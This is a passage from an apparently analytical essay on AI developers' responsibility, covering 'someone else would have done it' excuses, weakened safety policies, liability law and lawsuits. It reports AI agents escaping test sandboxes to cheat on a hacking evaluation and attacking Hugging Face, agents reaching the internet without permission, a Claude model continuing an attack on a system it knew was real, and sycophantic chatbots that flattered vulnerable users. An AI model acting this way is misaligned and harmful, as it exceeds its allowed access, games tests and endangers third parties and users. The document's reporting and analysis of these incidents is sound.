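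A reader objected that OpenAI had just had an enormous success with ChatGPT, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and the earlier GPT-3. The reader estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained on good sample conversations would have had much the same effect. He thought it mattered more that ordinary people could easily try ChatGPT, and that few of them had noticed how good the models already were.

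Another commenter doubted that RLHF depended on any one person. The commenter thought John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done "this or something else equally good".

The $10 billion estimate is a gross figure, like the total for people fed by ammonia. If a similar chatbot would have come out six months later without RLHF, the research only brought the investment forward by six months. That could still matter a great deal if the technology is dangerous, because it leaves less time to prepare. Christiano was judging his own work, which is a reason for caution, but his critics also knew the field well. Two months after ChatGPT came out, he and they could not agree even roughly on the size of the effect.

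### Hinton's excuse

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

It is partly true that others would have done Hinton's work without him. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the method for training neural networks that he helped popularize in 1986. But he kept working on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most researchers had lost interest in them. The short lags between AI companies in 2026 are not evidence of how long the field would have taken without him, because no rival companies were a few weeks behind in the 1980s.

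### Anthropic's argument

Unlike Hinton's excuse, Amodei's argument for Anthropic depends on the company making a difference. He writes that Anthropic's founders thought they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that refusing to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

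The argument relies on what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety methods and compete to look just as responsible. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is the defence of a conscientious insider, so Anthropic should be able to point to things a replacement would not have done. One example is its commitment in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

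These examples support the claim that Anthropic influences its rivals, but they do not show that it has made AI safer overall. To show that, someone would have to compare the risk that its good practices removed with the risk it added by speeding everyone up. Amodei acknowledges both effects and thinks the company's record supports its strategy, but does not estimate the size of either.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

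Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will deal with catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always warned that the company "might revise away key commitments" if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective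 from 8 July, still deals with rivals separately, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar clause, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

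Clauses like these make "someone else would have done it" part of company policy. They are reasonable up to a point, since a safeguard that only one company uses may burden that company heavily and prevent little harm. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer can give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. Each could then say that it added little to the risk, like the people in the mouse experiments who took the money because they expected someone else to.

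The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and so encourage companies to loosen them further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic, concluding that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. But it expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

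There is some evidence that commitments are weakening across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several companies now work with the military, including some that once broadly prohibited military use. This does not show that Anthropic's change caused the other companies' changes, since they all face the same competition.

### The November statement

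The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

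*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also says Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

The signers include Christopher Kutz, whose Complicity Principle applies even to people who made no difference to the outcome, and R. Jay Wallace, who sees blame as an attitude towards the wrongdoer. On either view, Anthropic could not escape blame just by showing that its rivals would have built the same models.

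The statement is weaker evidence about whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Its charges are mainly about hypocrisy, broken promises and ambition, and a company could be guilty of all three and still be more careful than whoever would have replaced it. The signers would also disagree about what should have happened instead, since they include Nate Soares, who leads an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

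Amodei's November essay answers part of the accusation. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The critics doubt this mainly because a company worth more than a trillion dollars has a very strong motive to keep believing it.

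### The people who left

Some employees have decided that they should not help build the models, even if someone else would take their place. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues as facing a dilemma much like George the chemist's. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton thinks that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public cannot see what happens inside these companies.

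Benton's solution was to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. This weakens the argument for staying, because it shows that a safety researcher can leave and still influence the AI companies. Amodei names METR as an example of the kind of organisation that should have evaluators inside those companies.

Coxon's resignation may have had the kind of side effect that Glover thought a refusal could have. It drew a lot of public attention, and within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development should slow down. But the timing doesn't prove a connection, and Amodei gives two other reasons for his change of mind: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had escaped, attacking Hugging Face in July.

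### When the rivals also want to slow down

Calls for a slowdown began before the resignations. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI lab employees, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

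Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The plan assumes that one company slowing down on its own would not achieve enough.

The lags partly support that assumption. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If a leader with a three-month lead stopped and its rivals carried on exactly as before, the world would gain at most three months, which is an eighth to a quarter of that extra year or two.

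But the rivals might not carry on exactly as before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all slowed down. If the companies' leaders mean what they now say, they may be playing a different game. The values in the table are made up, and higher numbers are better for the company.

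| The company's choice | If rivals slow down | If rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if a safer world matters more than winning | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point higher in either column. A company that values safety more than winning should slow down if it thinks its rivals are more likely than not to do the same. It needs a reason to trust them, which is why Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A company can make its rivals more willing to slow down by doing so first and letting outsiders confirm it.

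The calls for coordination weaken the claim that stopping alone would change nothing, because a company can't easily say that its rivals would race regardless when those rivals are publicly asking for a slowdown. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and he later told a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Benton thinks that companies that agreed to hold back together would risk breaking antitrust rules, but that risk doesn't prevent one company from slowing down by itself.

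There are good reasons not to rely too much on what the leaders say. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and a slowdown could help the leader keep its place. Calling for a slowdown also doesn't commit a company to one. Anthropic went on to release Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on Raschka's index in early December. This did not break a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting progress, but it did nothing to persuade rivals that Anthropic would hold back.

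Chinese developers are the hardest case, because they have not joined these calls and their best open model is about three months behind. If they were working independently, US companies could slow down for only about three months before losing their lead. But if Chinese developers get much of their speed from copying and distilling American models, they would slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

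## What do AI developers answer for when their models cause harm?

A frontier developer may have to answer for how it tested, released and monitored its model even if a rival would have built a similar one. How responsible it is depends mainly on what it knew about the danger and what it could have done to prevent the harm. Frontier developers usually know a lot about the dangers of their models because they look for them, but how much they can do after a release varies greatly.

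### Knowing the kind of harm but not the case

Before releasing a model, the leading companies test whether it could help people make biological or chemical weapons or break into computers. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), their safety frameworks also cover models that evade human control. After release, companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models.

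*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on how attackers used AI models. Attackers mostly used them to gather information, write malicious software and produce phishing messages, which sped up their work but rarely led to new kinds of attack. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were starting to explore using models to carry out break-ins. The first documented case of a language model running an entire ransomware operation (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) came in July 2026.

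Frontier developers therefore had a year's notice of this kind of crime. That was enough to make the harm foreseeable even though they could not have known who the victim would be, just as Ruth could foresee a poisoning without knowing whom her customer would poison.

If knowing about a danger makes a developer more blameworthy, the developer might prefer not to look for dangers. Negligence law removes most of the advantage of ignorance, because a developer can also be liable for dangers it should have known about. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people don't reward ignorance either.

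Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited 160 people in the United Kingdom and the United States for the fourth of five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, and analysed answers from 159. Everyone read about a popular AI system that had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank.

In the version 81 people read, a malicious user told the system to break into the bank. The developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version the other 78 read, the user only told the system to "generate money quickly" and then went shopping. The system turned to hacking without being told to, and the developer had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the problem.

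Participants rated each party from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages.

| | Blame, tests ignored | Blame, tests skipped | Could foresee the harm, tests ignored | Could foresee the harm, tests skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 77.77 | 82.23 | 80.77 | 61.67 |
| User | 87.54 | 36.42 | 71.33 | 25.08 |
| AI system | 49.19 | 68.49 | 53.47 | 60.51 |

Participants thought the developer that had run the tests was much better able to foresee the harm, but the difference in blame was small enough to be due to chance. This is surprising because releasing a system after seeing the danger is reckless, and most people would call that worse than carelessly failing to check.

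The study can't show that people reject this distinction, though, because the user's request also differed between the two versions. The malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the developer that ignored its tests. A cleaner experiment would change only what the developer did.

Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the hack would have been without each party. In the version with the malicious user, the average answer was 58.79 without the user and 28.73 without the developer. Participants seem to have thought that another criminal was easier to find than another such system, even though the story mentioned competitors. A developer may therefore struggle to persuade a jury that someone else would have built the system.

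### A product with no single use

The developer of a general-purpose product has to apply Hand's formula to each kind of misuse separately, because foreseeability alone isn't enough to make it responsible. Almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in kind, since a system that can write anything can also write threats. If foreseeability were enough, developers would answer for every crime in which somebody used a chatbot, just as paper manufacturers would answer for blackmail letters.

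A paper manufacturer can't stop someone from writing a threat on its paper, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse individual requests. The model's good uses justify offering it to the public, but they don't justify answering a request that the developer could have refused without losing any of those uses.

A filter that refuses bad requests usually refuses some good ones too. Suppose a model gets a million requests a month for help with computer security, and 100 come from criminals. A filter stops 90 of those but also blocks 1 per cent of the honest requests, or about 10,000. If each wrongly blocked request costs the user $20, the filter costs honest users $200,000 a month. If each criminal request it stops would have led to $5,000 of damage, it prevents $450,000 of damage a month, so the developer should use it.

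Now suppose that 60 per cent of the criminals the filter blocks switch to another company's model and do the same damage. The filter then prevents only $180,000 of damage, which is less than it costs. The developer can legitimately consider this replaceability, because a precaution is worth taking only for the harm it prevents. But the developer should still try to improve the filter. If its engineers can halve the number of honest requests it blocks, the cost falls to $100,000 and the filter is worth using again.

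Whether a filter is worth using also depends on the size of the damage. Someone who gets help making a dangerous virus could do so much harm that a filter would be worth using even if nearly everyone it blocked found help elsewhere. A developer should therefore accept far more wrongly blocked requests in biology than it would to stop phishing.

### What a developer can do after release

The ways of releasing a model leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

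| Form of release | What the developer can still do | Main continuing duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, open to the public | Monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Watch for misuse and act on warnings |
| Hosted, for selected customers | All of the above, for far fewer users | Choose customers carefully and secure every route to the model |
| Open weights | Publish warnings and safer versions, but not recall copies | Pass on new evidence of danger, since most precautions had to come before release |

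A developer's duty is clearest once someone has warned it of a specific danger. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. If the lawyer is right about the dates, OpenAI knew about the case and could easily have ended the man's access sooner.

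Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Happe and colleagues report that the company said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had got into the model through a supplier's systems. A developer that restricts a model because it is dangerous also has to make sure that its suppliers protect the model. Anthropic could still investigate and cut off access, which would have been impossible if the outsiders had downloaded the model.

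Restricting access to the model also shuts out honest defenders who are not on the list. Happe and colleagues propose that, in such cases, a developer should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to attack significantly more than it helps defence.

Releasing open weights is much like publishing a rifle design. Users can remove the safeguards, so the developer should test what the model can do without them and assume that people will later connect it to better tools. Happe and colleagues note that autonomous hacking used to require the best hosted models, but that small models people can run themselves now perform competitively. Having no control after release doesn't excuse the developer, because it chose to give up that control. Releasing the weights may still be right if the model adds little to what is already available, or if letting anyone study and adapt it does enough good.

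### Deliberate misuse by a user

After a gunman carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

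Whether the first part of this defence holds depends on what is in the chat logs. If the gunman asked ordinary questions, OpenAI is in the same position as Ruth when she was shown perfect forged papers. If he described his plan, OpenAI's computers held the evidence, and the question is whether the company should have had a system to detect it. No employee can read hundreds of millions of people's conversations, but software can search them for signs of violence and send the worst cases to a person.

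It is hard to judge whether AI companies should have to report users who seem to be planning violence. US courts have sometimes required therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but a therapist knows the patient and sees only a few dozen. A company that reported every alarming conversation would send the police to many people who were only writing fiction. A duty to stop helping such users is easier to defend than a duty to report them, since a mistaken refusal does much less damage than a mistaken police visit.

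Some precautions only work with honest users. Many AI agents ask a person to approve risky steps. Happe and colleagues call this a safety measure but not a security one, because an attacker will approve the attack. They also point out that responsibility is spread between the user, the company that made the model and whoever built the software that steers it. That makes it harder to say who should have acted, but it doesn't reduce what any one of them owed. A developer should still have made its model refuse requests the model could recognise as attacks, whoever wrote the software around it.

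### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the isolated computers where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. The company says they took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

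That is true, but people made the decisions that led to it. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had given them 198 tasks that none of its models had solved, with no easy way to give up. It had also trained the main model in a way that sometimes rewarded cheating. Singhal argues that people who say a model "went rogue" are describing a gap in human judgement as something the machine did, and that only people and institutions can answer for such a gap.

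The British case Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co is a good precedent, since a government department had to answer for what unsupervised young offenders did. The argument for holding a developer responsible for what its AI agents do is at least as strong, because nobody can hold the agents themselves to account.

OpenAI also had a warning. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios reported these signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was, and the company restarted the tests after making repairs. Pausing the tests until the two teams had shared what they knew would have been a minor burden, so this looks like negligence by the company, even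 if no single employee was careless.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

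Anthropic had less warning than OpenAI, but it admits that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even a risk that small matters when a company does so many runs. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they could not have complained or protected themselves. In such cases the duty to look for harm falls almost entirely on the developer.

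Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right attitude toward a forward-looking duty, but it doesn't settle how much blame its partner deserves.

The next developer to have such an incident will have less of an excuse. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts it, the two disclosures establish that "the risk is no longer hypothetical". In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that companies have since been investigating thousands of similar events, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the allegations are right, this kind of event became foreseeable long ago.

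### The strike on Minab

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

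AI's role in the strike has not been established, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

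To decide what Anthropic or Palantir should answer for, an investigator would need to know whether the software proposed the school as a target, whether Claude handled the information about it, and whether either system showed how old that information was. An officer working from the same outdated records without AI might have made the same mistake. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked on them at once over a long period.

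Amodei's point about the human decision does not fully protect a supplier from blame. The officer who approved the strike presumably did not know that it would hit a school full of children, so the decision was not an informed choice to kill them. And if software produces targets faster than people can check them, its makers should expect mistaken approvals. Maven is meant to help choose targets, so using it this way would not be misuse.

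Perhaps neither company deserves blame for Minab. But reasonable suspicion is enough to create a duty to explain, and a company can't explain what it can't find out. Before selling a model for choosing targets, a developer should insist on enough access to learn what the model did when a strike goes wrong, or on an independent investigator who has that access. If the military refuses, the developer has a strong reason not to sell it the model.

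### Duties to disclose and liability for harm

Most of the new laws on frontier AI make companies assess, publish or report risks. They do not compensate anyone whom a model injures.

| Law | What it requires of developers | What an injured person can claim under it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Nothing |
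| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Pay for damage caused by a defective product | Compensation, without proving carelessness |
| US negligence and product-liability law | Pay for harm caused by carelessness or a defect | Compensation, if the claim succeeds |

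The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Besides disclosure, the European rules require companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, under what Singhal identifies as Article 55 of the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the first test of enforcement. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

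*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research. They may be right about the law, but the exemption is morally irrelevant because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the research.

Whether a developer broke a disclosure law is a separate question from whether it caused harm. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous. The dispute is about whether OpenAI kept its published commitments, which it could have broken without hurting anyone. A company could also publish a weak framework, follow it exactly, and release a dangerous model. Disclosure still matters for blame because it creates a dated record of what the company knew, which is the best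 protection against judging it in hindsight.

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and, as Singhal notes, the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume either point if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. If a defect contributed to the damage, a criminal's part in causing it does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so Hart and Honoré's rule does not protect the company. Companies can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence Midgley could have used for CFCs.

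The directive compensates only people, not companies, and it doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It would not have compensated Hugging Face, and OpenAI's research model, which was behind most of the attack, was never on the market anyway. Liability under the directive is also little evidence of blame, because a company may have to pay even if it did everything a careful developer could.

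### Lawsuits and defences

Most of the leading American lawsuits concern people harmed through long conversations with a chatbot. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from several California courts, including one over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with and flatter users.

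A federal judge has also let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar state case. Courthouse News reports that the judge accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law on whether he had to stop the federal suit. He ruled on procedure, not on whether OpenAI caused the deaths.

If the claims are true, these cases are more like leaded petrol than Ruth's drum, because the product did harm while people used it much as the company intended.

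Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. Iowa adds a separate claim about how the company tested its agents. A developer that advertises its product as safe gives people a reason to be less careful, so it has a greater responsibility to them than a developer that makes no such claim.

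Developers have several defences that do not depend on what they knew. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, they will likely begin with Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence is much stronger for a website that hosts a stranger's threats than for a chatbot's developer, who built the system that wrote the words.

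Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, raised a free-speech defence when it was sued over another teenager's suicide. Futurism reports that the judge, Anne Conway, was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and let product-liability claims against the company and Google go ahead. Even if a higher court disagreed, a company can have the right to publish something and still be careless in publishing it.

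Another defence is that a chatbot is a service, not a product. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), this matters in US law because courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unsettled whether strict product liability covers language models. It adds that negligence claims will probably depend on causation. The distinction between a service and a product may decide a lawsuit, but it has no moral weight, because a careless service can kill people just as a defective product can.

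Developers might also offer the weak excuse that nobody can point to the defect, because nobody can trace a model's answer to a particular piece of programming. The National Law Review raises this as a possible obstacle for plaintiffs. But plaintiffs can criticise the decisions people made about a model, such as rewarding it for pleasing users or leaving it able to continue a conversation about suicide for hours, without explaining every number inside it. If the developer could have made a version that ended such conversations and offered help, that version is a safer alternative design, whether or not anyone understands how the original produced a particular sentence.

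Causation is a much better defence. Many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger, and some might have died without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise in a single case, so a court can only look at what the person was like before, what the chatbot wrote and whether a safer design would probably have changed the outcome. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families were still in a San Francisco courtroom on 1 December 2026, finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Doubt about causation could defeat a claim for compensation, but it would not show that OpenAI had been careful. If a developer knew that its chatbot encouraged suicidal users and left it unchanged, the developer acted wrongly towards all of them, including those who survived.
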